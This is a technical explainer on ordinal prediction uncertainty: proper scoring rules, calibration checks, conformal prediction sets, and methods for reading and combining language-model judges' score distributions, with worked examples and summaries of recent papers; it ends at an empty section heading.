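A calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose patients like A, B and C are equally common and their probabilities are all correct. Levels 1 to 5 then occur across the population with frequencies of about 0.22, 0.10, 0.37, 0.10 and 0.22. A model that gives every patient these base rates is calibrated, because the outcomes match them overall. But a hospital that used it would escalate everyone, including patients like A, who are never at risk of level 5.

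Less extreme versions of the problem are harder to notice. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a well-calibrated model may give the same probabilities, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, to an easy case and a hard one. About 70 percent of such predictions are correct, but the user cannot tell from calibration which ones.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

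A scoring rule gives a penalty to each pair of a predicted distribution and an outcome. Two of them appeared in the previous section: the log loss, also called the log score, which depends only on the probability of the true level, and the ranked probability score, or RPS. As a formula, the RPS is

RPS = Σ (Fₖ − 1{Y ≤ k})²

The sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1, and 1{Y ≤ k} is 1 if the outcome is level k or lower and 0 otherwise. For A, the running totals are 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. If the outcome is level 3, the four indicators are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If the outcome is level 5, all four indicators are 0, and the score is 0.01 + 0.81 + 1 = 1.82.

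| | Outcome is 3 | Outcome is 5 | Average if the distribution is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, RPS | 0.02 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| B, RPS | 0.325 | 1.225 | 0.775 |
| A, log score | 0.22 | infinite | 0.64 |
| B, log score | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.57 |

The narrow distribution scores better when the outcome is 3 and worse when it is 5. Some researchers divide the RPS by K − 1 so that it lies between 0 and 1. This turns 1.82 into 0.455 but does not affect comparisons between forecasts on the same scale.

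Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty should report the true probabilities. For the RPS, suppose the true running total at a split is F and the forecaster reports G. The expected penalty at that split is

F(1 − G)² + (1 − F)G² = F(1 − F) + (G − F)²

The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only if G = F. For the log score, the expected penalty exceeds the entropy of the true distribution by Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), where pₖ is the true probability of outcome k and qₖ is the reported one. This excess is never negative, and it is zero only if the report is correct.

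A small change to the ranked probability score (RPS) can stop it from rewarding honest forecasts. If the RPS used absolute differences instead of squared ones, it would equal the average distance between the true level and the levels in the forecast, weighted by their forecast probabilities. Haas and Hüllermeier illustrate the problem with this kind of loss using three equally likely levels. A forecast that gives each level its true probability of one third has an expected loss of 0.89, while one that puts all the probability on the middle level has an expected loss of 0.67, so a model trained on this loss would learn to overstate its certainty.

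The log score ignores the order of the levels. Suppose the outcome is level 5 and two forecasts each gave it a probability of 0.40. The first put the remaining 0.60 on level 4, and the second put it on level 1. Their log scores are equal, but their ranked probability scores are 0.36 and 1.44.

The RPS changes little when a small tail probability is wrong. In an earlier example, the plug-in prediction gave death a probability of 0.13 percent, while the posterior predictive probability was 1.7 percent. If 1.7 percent is the true probability and the only outcomes are death and survival, reporting 0.13 percent instead raises the expected log score by about 32 percent but the expected RPS by only about 1.5 percent. A developer concerned about rare disasters should not rely on the RPS alone.

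A good score also doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) explains that proper scores combine calibration with sharpness, so an accurate model can score well while its probabilities are off. For example, a model for the mixed population could give patients like C the correct distribution but give A's distribution to both patients like A and patients like B. Its average RPS would be 0.72, between the 0.65 of the fully correct model and the 0.77 of the calibrated base rates. It beats the base rates even though it gives level 5 a probability of zero for a group in which one patient in ten reaches it.

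### Checking the tails one at a time

Testing full calibration directly is rarely practical. Even if a model rounded every probability to the nearest tenth, there would be 1,001 possible distributions over five levels, and checking each one would require enough patients to estimate five frequencies.

The most common shortcut is to check only the most probable level. To compute the expected calibration error, one sorts predictions into bins by their top probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of correct predictions. Simeone warns that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. The measure also misses errors elsewhere in the distribution. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a forecast gives three classes the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, while the outcomes occur with frequencies 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The forecast passes the check perfectly, although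 it names the wrong class as the most probable and gives the third class three times its actual frequency.

A bar chart of predicted and observed frequencies shows every level but averages over all patients, so even the base-rate model would pass this check. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) calls such charts useless for ordinal models, because even the simplest of these models often has parameters that let it reproduce the overall frequencies.

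It recommends a reliability diagram for each running total instead. A reliability diagram plots how often an event occurred against its predicted probability, so a calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. A five-level scale needs four diagrams, one for each split. Since 1 − Fₖ is the probability of a level above k, these diagrams check the tail probabilities a hospital acts on.

Säilynoja (2023), in *Calibrarion of Ordinal Posterior Predictions*, demonstrates the method on 1,500 artificial observations from five overlapping groups with means of 1 to 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Säilynoja fitted two models to standardised data but deliberately left the standard deviation unscaled in one, so that it was about one and a half times too large. The bar charts showed no major difference, but the reliability diagrams showed that the faulty model was considerably underconfident.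 For an observation at exactly 3, the correct probability of group 1 or 2 is about 11 percent, while the faulty model would give about 23 percent.

A model can pass all four diagrams without being fully calibrated. Each diagram pools patients who share one tail probability but may differ in the others, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Separate diagrams for age groups or hospitals would reveal some of these errors, but they need more data. Rare levels are the hardest to check. Among 1,000 patients who each have a 1 percent risk of death, anything from 4 to 17 deaths would be unsurprising, so the check could not reliably distinguish a true risk of 0.6 percent from one of 1.5 percent.

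### Prediction sets that are right on average

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether the probabilities are right. It uses past errors to build prediction sets that contain the true level with a chosen probability, 1 − α, however bad the model is. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the data, and set aside n other cases.
2. For each of these cases, compute a score that is high when the true level fits the prediction badly.
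3. Sort the scores, and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, include every level whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 cases and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new patient comes from the same population, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the threshold. This requires only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

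On an ordered scale, most researchers want prediction sets without gaps. *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, Ordinal-APS, which starts from the most probable level and keeps adding the more probable neighbour. The paper's own method finds the shortest interval that includes the most probable level and has enough probability. On three datasets, its intervals were on average about 14 percent shorter than those from earlier methods.

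*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) uses the RPS as the score in step 2. This always gives an interval around the median, because the RPS changes by 2Fₖ − 1 from level k to level k + 1, just as the expected absolute error does. In the paper's experiments, when these sets missed the true level, they tended to miss it by less than other methods' sets did, although they were not always the shortest. In an example with probabilities of 0.09, 0.12, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.35 for levels 1 to 5, growing the set step by step from the most probable level leads to {1, 2, 3}. The RPS leads to {3, 4, 5}, which has more probability and smaller misses on average. The comparison is unfair to the method of Zhang and colleagues, which does not grow the set step by step and would also choose {3, 4, 5} for any required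 probability between 0.61 and 0.79.

The guarantee holds on average over patients, so it may mean little for any one of them, as the three earlier patients show. Suppose again that their types are equally common, and that the hospital asks for 85 percent coverage. With many calibration cases, the RPS threshold is 1.005.

| | Score of level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Set | Probability that the set is right |
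|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.82 | {2, 3, 4} | 1.00 |
| B | 1.225 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.625 | 1.225 | {2, 3, 4} | 0.60 |
| C | 1.005 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 1.005 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 1.00 |

Average coverage is 87 percent, as guaranteed. But the sets miss the true outcome for 40 percent of patients like B, and half of those misses are at level 5. A and B also receive the same set, so a user who sees only the sets cannot tell which patient needs escalation. A guarantee of coverage for each individual case would be much stronger, but Haas and colleagues note that methods that assume nothing about the distribution cannot give one in general.

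Requiring sets without gaps can also hide useful information. For C, the set {1, 5} has a probability of 0.90 and would show that the middle levels are unlikely, whereas a doctor learns nothing from the full scale. Haas and colleagues defend the full scale with the example of advanced melanoma, where some physicians might expect survival of less than a year and others, impressed by immunotherapy, much more than five. A set with only those two answers would understate the uncertainty because it is small. This is a good objection to measuring uncertainty by the size of a set, but it doesn't justify hiding the gap from a user who has to choose the next test. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024) offers methods for both kinds of set.

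### When a single peak hides a division

Many models for ordered levels cannot produce a distribution like C's, or are trained to avoid it, because their designers assume that probabilities should decrease on both sides of a single peak. *Unimodal Distributions for Ordinal Regression* (2023) proposes imposing this shape through either a network architecture that can produce no other or a training penalty for departing from it.

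The assumption of a single peak is often reasonable. Yamasaki (2026), in *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression*, estimated the distributions in 21 datasets. In 14 of them, more than 80 percent of cases had a single peak, and most of the departures elsewhere were tiny. When training data are scarce, a model restricted to single-peaked distributions is also less likely to fit noise. However, 16 of the datasets were made by cutting a continuous number into five or ten groups, which favours a single peak. Levels that people assign by judgement can have more than one peak. The car maker's goodwill decisions, for example, were concentrated at 0 and 100 percent.

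If the division is real, forcing a single peak can do serious harm. *Unimodal probability distributions for deep ordinal classification* (2017) builds its predictions from the binomial or Poisson distribution. The binomial distribution that fits C best gives the five levels probabilities of 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.06. This lowers the probability of level 5 from 45 to 6 percent, below the hospital's 10 percent threshold, so a patient who urgently needs escalation looks like a moderate case. A more flexible single-peaked model fits better but still cannot have peaks at both ends. The best fit by log score has its peak at one end, with a probability of 0.45, and gives every other level about 0.14. The 2017 paper notes that some ordinal problems may need more than one peak.

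Penalties can distort the spread even when there is only one peak. Yamasaki shows that earlier penalties, meant only to change the shape of the predictions, also flattened them. He proposes a penalty that does not affect single-peaked distributions.

The training loss can have a similar effect without any explicit constraint. Haas and Hüllermeier compared seven kinds of ensemble on the 23 datasets from their earlier work. They trained four with the log score and three with methods designed for ordered levels. One of the three, trained with the squared earth mover's distance, which for a single true level is the same as the RPS, had the lowest expected calibration error. Its error was 0.017, compared with 0.040 to 0.067 for the four trained with the log score. But those four were better at ranking cases by uncertainty, so a hospital that wants to know which predictions to review might do better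 with one of them, despite its worse calibration.

Haas and Hüllermeier blame a bias towards compressed, single-peaked distributions. This is plausible for quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that another of the losses optimises, and the ensemble trained with that loss ranked cases worst. But the bias can't be the whole explanation for the earth mover's distance. The RPS is proper, so training on it with enough data and a flexible enough model would recover both of C's peaks. A more likely cause, which they also mention, is the RPS's weak penalty for errors in small tails.

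### Correcting a language model with a few labels

Language models are an example of how wrong a stated spread can be. In *CORDIAL*, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) asked four open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to rate texts on an ordered scale, and derived the probability of each rating from the models' scores for the possible answers. The texts were Amazon reviews in three product categories, rated from one to five stars, and transcribed speech segments from videos, rated for sentiment on seven levels.

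The probability given to the top answer averaged between 0.92 and 0.96, so a user who took the distributions literally would have expected that answer to be right more than 90 percent of the time. The main model, with 7 billion parameters, had the right top answer for 66 to 75 percent of the reviews, depending on the category, and for only 32 percent of the speech segments.

The errors also had a direction. Reviewers tended to give more stars than the model predicted, while the true sentiment of the speech segments was closer to neutral. Lowering the model's confidence cannot correct this. The simplest method mixes the model's probabilities q with the base rates π:

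corrected probability = βq + (1 − β)π

Suppose five stars have a base rate of 50 percent, but among reviews for which the model puts all its probability on four stars, 70 percent have five. The formula gives five stars a probability of (1 − β) × 0.50 for these reviews, which cannot exceed 50 percent even when β is 0 and the correction uses only the base rates. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to flatten or sharpen the probabilities, cannot correct this error either, because it never changes which level is most probable.

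CORDIAL treats the model's answer as a noisy measurement of the true level and learns how to correct it from a few labelled texts. For each level y that the model might report, it spreads probability over the true levels z in a bell shape:

G(z | y) ∝ exp[−κ(z − (sy + d))²]

The corrected distribution averages these bell shapes, using the model's own probabilities as weights, and then mixes in the base rates. It has five parameters:

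- the temperature τ, which softens the model's original probabilities
- the offset d, which moves every prediction up or down the scale
- the gain s, which stretches or compresses the scale
- the concentration κ, which sets how narrow each bell shape is
- the strength ρ, which is the weight on the model as opposed to the base rates

With an offset of 0.6, a gain of 1 and a concentration of 1, a confident answer of four stars becomes a bell shape centred on 4.6. Before base rates are included, five stars have a probability of 52 percent, four stars 43 percent and three stars 5 percent. A second version of the correction uses only the mean of the model's distribution and gives a single bell shape. Wang and colleagues consider it suitable for labels that are rounded averages, like those for the speech segments, but it would erase a real split between distant levels.

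Because there are only five parameters, CORDIAL can average its predictions over their posterior instead of relying on one best estimate. Averaging lowered the log score by up to 0.134 nats with ten labels or fewer, and made no difference with 100 or more. CORDIAL then combines these corrections with three standard ones, including temperature scaling. The table compares average log scores for the main model after 20 labels. "Standard combination" uses only the three standard corrections, and the last row is for a forecaster who gives every level the same probability.

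| | Music | Beauty | Software | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 1.34 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 5.81 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.68 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 2.02 |
| Standard combination | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.38 |
| CORDIAL | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.33 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.95 |

On three of the four sets of texts, the uncorrected distribution was worse than equal probabilities, even though the model's top answers were far better than chance. Most of the improvement comes from correcting the model at all. The five-parameter part improves on the standard combination by 0.02 to 0.06 nats. This gain matters because labels are expensive, and the standard combination would need 28 to 54 labels to match CORDIAL with 20. Across the four models, CORDIAL had the best log score of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings with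 5 to 100 labels. Putting the labelled texts in the main model's prompt as examples gave similar accuracy but a worse log score, 2.3 to 3.3 times as high.

Dirichlet calibration is a more flexible correction that can link any reported level to any true level, which requires 30 parameters on a five-level scale. Each parameter adds roughly 1/(2n) to the expected log score when there are n labels, so the 25 extra parameters add about 0.63 nats at 20 labels but only 0.01 at 1,000. The extra flexibility helps once this increase is smaller than the error caused by CORDIAL's simpler form. Dirichlet calibration became clearly better at 500 to 2,000 labels, within a factor of two of what this reasoning predicts.

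With few labels, the flexible method can also reverse the order of neighbouring levels, so that a higher rating from the model leads to a lower prediction. After training on 20 labels, 45 to 70 percent of its fits clearly reversed at least one pair, compared with at most 10 percent for CORDIAL's combined predictions. Wang and colleagues prove that the five-parameter correction by itself preserves the order when the model's answers are near certain.

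A correction that is right for a population can still be wrong for one person. Some people consistently give more stars than their words suggest, and a check on the pooled data cannot show this. When Wang and colleagues added a separate shift for each author, the log score improved by a further 0.04 to 0.10 nats for authors with at least eleven earlier texts.

### A changed population

All these methods use cases with known outcomes and assume that new cases will resemble them. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 5 percent of patients die, then adopted by a hospital where 10 percent die. If patients who die have the same mix of symptoms at both hospitals, and so do patients who survive, a predicted risk of 10 percent should be about 19 percent at the second hospital. The reliability diagrams from the first hospital would not show this error, and the conformal guarantee would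 no longer apply, because the old and new patients are not exchangeable.

That error is easy to correct if someone knows the new death rate. Correction is much harder if the link between symptoms and outcomes has changed, for example because of a new treatment or a different laboratory test. Simeone suggests considering every distribution within some distance of the old one and choosing the action whose worst result across them is least bad. But the user has to decide how large a change to allow for, and past data from a stable period do not show this.

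Acting on the predictions can change the outcomes used to check them. If escalation works, fewer of the patients with a high predicted risk of level 5 will reach it, and the model will appear to exaggerate their risk. A developer who recalibrated the model on those outcomes would lower the predicted risk for the patients escalation had helped. Comparing predictions with outcomes cannot show what would have happened without escalation, so the hospital needs to record who was escalated and estimate this separately.

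## What is lost when a language model's rating is reduced to one score?

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models to rate text, such as students' essays, translations and the answers of other language models. The prompt might ask for a score from 1 to 5, and the software usually keeps only the number the model writes. But the model computes a probability for each possible score before writing one. The CORDIAL experiments showed that these probabilities can be badly overconfident, but they can still help to distinguish two texts that have the same most probable score.

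### Reading the probabilities or repeating the question

Before a language model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At the point where the score belongs, a user can read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5". Other tokens always get some probability, so the user divides each of the five by their sum so that they add up to 1. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model rates a blog post about Hawaii. Score 3 has a probability of 0.622 and score 4 has 0.378, with almost nothing on the rest. The most probable score is 3, and the mean is 3.38.

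Some providers reveal only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for five scores but not always for a finer scale. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked GPT-4o for immediate scores from 1 to 99. The visible score tokens had only about 90 percent of the probability on average.

The alternative is to run the same prompt several times with randomness switched on and count how often each score appears. This works even if the provider hides the probabilities, but each sample requires another run and the resulting estimate is coarse. With five samples, a score that has a 20 percent probability will be missing about a third of the time.

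If the model writes its score immediately, both methods estimate the same distribution, provided the randomness setting leaves the probabilities unchanged. They differ if the model first writes out its reasoning, r, because the probability of a score then depends on the reasoning that came before it:

P(score) = Σ P(r) P(score | r)

The overall probability of a score is a sum over every explanation r the model might have written before giving it. Token probabilities read after one explanation give only P(score | r), while repeated sampling estimates the whole sum. Suppose half of the possible explanations lead to a near-certain 2 and the other half to a near-certain 4. Any single run would look certain, but five runs would produce both scores 94 percent of the time.

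Both methods use one set of trained weights, so neither measures epistemic uncertainty.

### The mean against the top score

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether using the distribution makes a model a better judge. They used GPT-4o and three small open models, one of them trained specifically for evaluation. The test data were 2,985 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, and people had already decided which was better. In the simplest setting, the model scored each answer separately from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won. A correct winner earned one point and a tie earned half a point.

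The table shows the accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, when the winner is the answer with the higher top score or the higher mean:

| Judge | Top score, after reasoning | Mean, after reasoning | Top score, no reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

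The mean won in every row. Overall, it won 92 of 120 comparisons, a set that included prompts showing the model both answers at once.

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, Llama gave both answers the same top score in 35 percent of the RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 69 percent of the time, while a tie counts as 50 percent. That 19-point difference on 35 percent of the pairs adds about 6.7 points to overall accuracy, nearly all of the 7.1-point gain in the table. When the top scores differed, the two methods were about equally accurate.

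Using a finer scale instead of the probabilities did not make the top score more accurate here. On a scale from 1 to 99, Llama's accuracy with the top score was almost unchanged at 72.0 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 84.0 to 81.7. One likely reason is that models give round numbers more probability. In one test, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of 5 a probability of 0.036, and the numbers next to it only 0.002. The top score therefore tends to be a round number, so ties remain common.

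Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried cautious scores. Subtracting a measure of downside spread from the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench by about half a point. Another method took the lowest score to which the model assigned at least a 1 percent probability. With Llama on MT-Bench, this method's accuracy was 79.2 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for the median. Fewer ties can account for this whole difference, since the median tied on 40 percent of the pairs and the cautious score on only 23 percent, so the result does not show that the lower tail is informative.

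### Reasoning narrows the distribution

Asking the model to explain itself before scoring narrowed its distribution over scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. Few scores are consistent with a written explanation such as "mostly accurate but shallow".

When the researchers took the mean of the model's scores, skipping the reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases. When the model scored each answer separately on RewardBench, skipping the reasoning raised the average accuracy of the mean by 6.5 points and that of the most likely score by only 1.4. Reasoning did help the small models choose the better of two answers without scoring them. On MT-Bench, Prometheus was right 75 percent of the time with reasoning and 33 percent without it.

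These results don't show that reasoning makes judges worse in general. The experiment used one reasoning prompt per setting and one piece of reasoning, r, per rating, so it measured P(score | r), not the average over r. Averaging over several pieces of reasoning might restore much of the lost spread. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, before most developers trained models to reason at length.

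A wide predicted distribution is only a weak sign that people would disagree about a text. On MT-Bench, the rank correlation between the spread of the model's distribution and the spread of human judgments was mostly between 0.14 and 0.27. On another dataset, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for correctness but about zero for verbosity. Still, GPT-4o's full distribution on that dataset was closer to the distribution of human ratings than any single score was. For helpfulness, its average distance was 0.188 of the scale, compared with 0.218 for the most probable score and 0.221 for the mean.

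### Does the mean preserve the information?

*TrustJudge* addresses an inconsistency in which a model may give answer X a lower score than answer Y but choose X when it compares the two directly. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute this to the use of the most probable score, which they say maps "distinct belief states to the same output score". They propose using the mean on a 100-point scale instead, and offer a proof that the mean preserves information the most probable score loses.

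In the proof, a model gives probability 1 − ε to one score, s, and ε to another, t, with ε below one half. The most probable score is s for every such ε, but the mean is s + ε(t − s), which changes with ε. If s is 4 and t is 5, the mean is 4.1 when ε is 0.1 and 4.4 when ε is 0.4, while the most probable score is 4 both times.

One number fully describes a distribution over two fixed scores, but a distribution over five scores has four free numbers, so the mean alone can't determine it. Suppose three essays receive the distributions of patients A, B and C, which all have a mean of 3. A teacher could accept the 3 for essay A. Essay C might be excellent if its central claim is true and worthless if it is false, so the teacher should check the claim before giving any grade.

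Reporting only the mean can hide a difference in the most likely score. A text with a two-thirds chance of a 4 and a one-third chance of a 1 has a mean of 3, the same as a text that is certain to get a 3, but the most likely score is 4 for the first text and 3 for the second.

The printed formula for the remedy also looks wrong because it exponentiates the probabilities before dividing by their sum. On a five-point scale, a model that was certain of a 5 would then have a mean rating of only 3.51. The step makes sense if the inputs are logarithms of probabilities, which the researchers probably used.

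In their experiments, Wang, Song and colleagues measured how often the scores conflicted with the model's direct comparisons. They also tested G-Eval, an earlier method that multiplies each score by its raw probability and adds up the results. The conflict rates, in percent, were:

| Judge | Top score | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65 | 29.50 | 29.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73 | 25.31 | 23.75 |
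| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32 | 15.77 | 14.89 |
| GPT-4o | 27.95 | 23.18 | 22.60 |

G-Eval had already achieved most of the reduction, and TrustJudge added another 0.35 to 1.56 points. Ties inflate the benefit of both methods. If two answers have the same score but the direct comparison picks a winner, the study counts this as a conflict. A mean almost never ties, so it avoids these conflicts, but breaking ties at random would also remove about half of them. The mean was also not clearly more accurate. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer to the human-checked reference score than the top score was in 45 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the model.

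### Combining distributions from several judges

If several models rate the same text, a user can average their scores or combine their distributions first and compute a score afterwards. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, take the second approach. Their method multiplies the judges' probabilities for each score:

qₖ ∝ Π (pₖⱼ)^(wⱼ/T)

Here pₖⱼ is the probability that judge j gives to score k, and wⱼ is the judge's weight. A small neural network, trained on human ratings, sets the weights separately for each text. The temperature T is 0.7, which sharpens the result. The final output is the mean of the combined distribution.

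Suppose one judge splits its probability evenly between scores 1 and 5, while another gives 0.1 to score 1, 0.5 to score 3 and 0.4 to score 5. Their means are 3 and 3.6, which average to 3.3. Multiplying the distributions with equal weights and T = 1 gives one third to score 1 and two thirds to score 5, with a mean of 3.67. The second judge rates a 5 as four times as likely as a 1, which helps to resolve the first judge's even split. But the product also rules out score 3, which the second judge rated most likely, because the first judge gave it no probability. Liu and colleagues add a tiny constant to every probability so that none is exactly zero, and they acknowledge that one bad judge can still spoil the result.

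The JudgeMoE experiments used six open models, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters each, to rate summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation. Across ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, JudgeMoE's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for the same kind of product with equal weights. The best single judge in each setting averaged 0.341, as did a product whose fixed weights allowed for the judges' shared errors, but the confidence intervals for JudgeMoE's gains over these two include zero. With six more settings, its gain over the best single judge was 0.039, which was statistically significant, and it was ahead in 12 of the 16, though many of the settings share data and are not independent. The gain over the fixed weights was 0.025 and still inconclusive.

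JudgeMoE did worse than the best single judge on both scales for a set of conversations, and on translations rated from 1 to 5. In the translation case, a weak judge had lowered the pool's result. Keeping only the two judges that did best on validation data and retraining raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.16, slightly above the best single judge. Adding a strong evaluator can also lower the result. On translations rated from 1 to 10, COMET, a specialised translation metric, reached 0.43 alone, but adding it to a pool of three judges lowered their combined result from 0.25 to 0.16.

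The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.78 between their errors. If all six had errors of the same size, averaging their scores would reduce the error variance by only about 19 percent.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the shape of the distributions. When Liu and colleagues gave their method only the judges' top scores, the correlation was 0.263. It was 0.310 with only the means and 0.367 with both. Adding further summaries of the probabilities, such as entropy, raised it to 0.378, but this difference was not statistically significant. The top score and the mean together seem to provide most of what the distribution offers for predicting an average human rating. However, each text had a single number as its target, so the task could hardly reward anything else. The results therefore provide little evidence about how useful the full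 distribution is to someone who needs to know the chance of a very low rating.

### Flagging wrong grades

A school that grades with a language model might want teachers to check the uncertain grades. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 measures of uncertainty for this purpose in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* They used 14 sets of student answers, on subjects from essay writing to chemistry, with grades from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Fourteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded each answer five times with each of three kinds of prompt.

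Four measures used only the five grades: their entropy, the share of the most common grade, the gap between the two most common grades, and the number of different grades. The other ten measured how similar the model's written outputs were, for example by the words they shared. Li and colleagues ranked the measures from 1 (best) to 14 in every setting and averaged the ranks:

| Measure | Separating right grades from wrong | Ranking by size of error |
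|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the grades | 4.71 | 5.44 |
| Share of the most common grade | 4.82 | 5.50 |
| Gap between the top two grades | 5.20 | 5.67 |
| Number of different grades | 5.86 | 6.55 |
| Best text measure (average word overlap) | 6.97 | 6.69 |

Entropy came first on both, but the best measure varied between questions and models. With Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate grader, text measures did better on the two public datasets that Li and colleagues examined closely. They attribute this to the model's more coherent explanations. Another possible reason is that a strong model often repeats the same grade, so the grade counts provide little information.

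None of the four grade measures uses the order of the grades, so grades of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 count as no more uncertain than 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. Li and colleagues stress that grades are ordinal but did not test measures such as Leik's, which would distinguish these sets. Entropy's lead over the best text measure is smaller for the size of errors than for whether a grade is right, so it would be natural to try a measure that uses the order.

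Average ranks also don't show whether the best measure is good enough. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) report absolute figures for a simpler task, in which the model decides whether a student's answer meets one requirement. They tested seven open models on three datasets and compared token probability, agreement among five samples, and the model's own confidence rating from 1 to 10. They mainly measured calibration, but they also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence values assigned at random would score about 0.5. Averaged over small or large models on each dataset, the three methods scored between 0.54 and 0.66.

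Repeated sampling was a poor guide to which grades were wrong because the samples seldom disagreed. All five samples gave the same grade in 89.5 percent of cases, yet more than a fifth of the majority grades were wrong, so at least half of the wrong grades must have been unanimous.

The written confidence rating was the best calibrated, with an average error of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for sampling and 0.235 for token probability. But a school deciding which grades to check needs to rank them by how likely they are to be wrong, and among the large models token probability did this better on two of the three datasets. If the school accepted errors in 10 percent of the automatic grades, the large models' confidence ratings would let it automate only 31 percent of the grading on the most favourable dataset and 4 percent on the least favourable.

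### Strict graders and better systems

So far the uncertainty has been about one text. A company choosing between two chatbots needs to know which one gets better ratings on average, and a strict or biased grader can distort the answer. *Skewed Score*, by Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, shows how to jointly estimate the grader's bias and the difference between the systems.

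They use a Bayesian version of the ordered logit, with scores from 1 to 10. The log-odds of a score of j or lower are cⱼ − φ, where cⱼ is a cutpoint and

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × system

The grader variable is +1 for a language model and −1 for a human. The system variable is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. The graders therefore differ by 2β₁ and the systems by 2β₂. If 2β₁ is −1, an answer with a 50 percent chance of getting an 8 or better from the human has a 27 percent chance of getting one from the model.

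The two effects can be separated because both graders rate answers from both systems. A strict grader lowers the ratings of A and B alike, so the difference between them remains. If the human had rated only A and the model only B, a strict grader would be indistinguishable from a worse system in the ratings.

A grader may also favour one system, perhaps because the same developer made both the grader and the system. Dubois and colleagues add a separate term for each pair of grader and system. Favouritism would appear as a larger gap between A and B under one grader than under another. When there are many graders, their model also estimates an average strictness for humans and another for language models, and individual graders vary around their group's average.

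In one example, the graders mostly agree about which answers are better but differ in how generous they are. A standard measure of their agreement is below zero, which on its own suggests that the ratings are chaotic, but removing each grader's estimated strictness raises it substantially. Correcting for generosity would therefore be more useful than replacing the graders. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover such patterns, but not how biased real graders are.

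The posterior distributions of β₁ and β₂ describe uncertainty about averages. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero as ratings accumulate, but the uncertainty about a single new rating does not. Suppose two systems average 3.5 and 3.4 over 10,000 independent ratings each, with a standard deviation of 1. The difference of 0.1 has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the company can be confident that the first system gets better ratings on average. But if ratings followed a continuous bell curve, a random answer from the first system would be rated higher than a random answer from the second only about 53 percent of the time.

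More ratings do not remove a bias. If the grader favours the first system by 0.1, that bias accounts for the whole difference, and another 10,000 ratings from the same grader would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Similarly, asking one model to grade a single essay a hundred times gives a precise estimate of that model's average score, but a teacher who wants to know whether the score is right needs evidence from outside the model, such as human grades for similar essays.

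## Do people rely on a model more wisely when they see its distribution?

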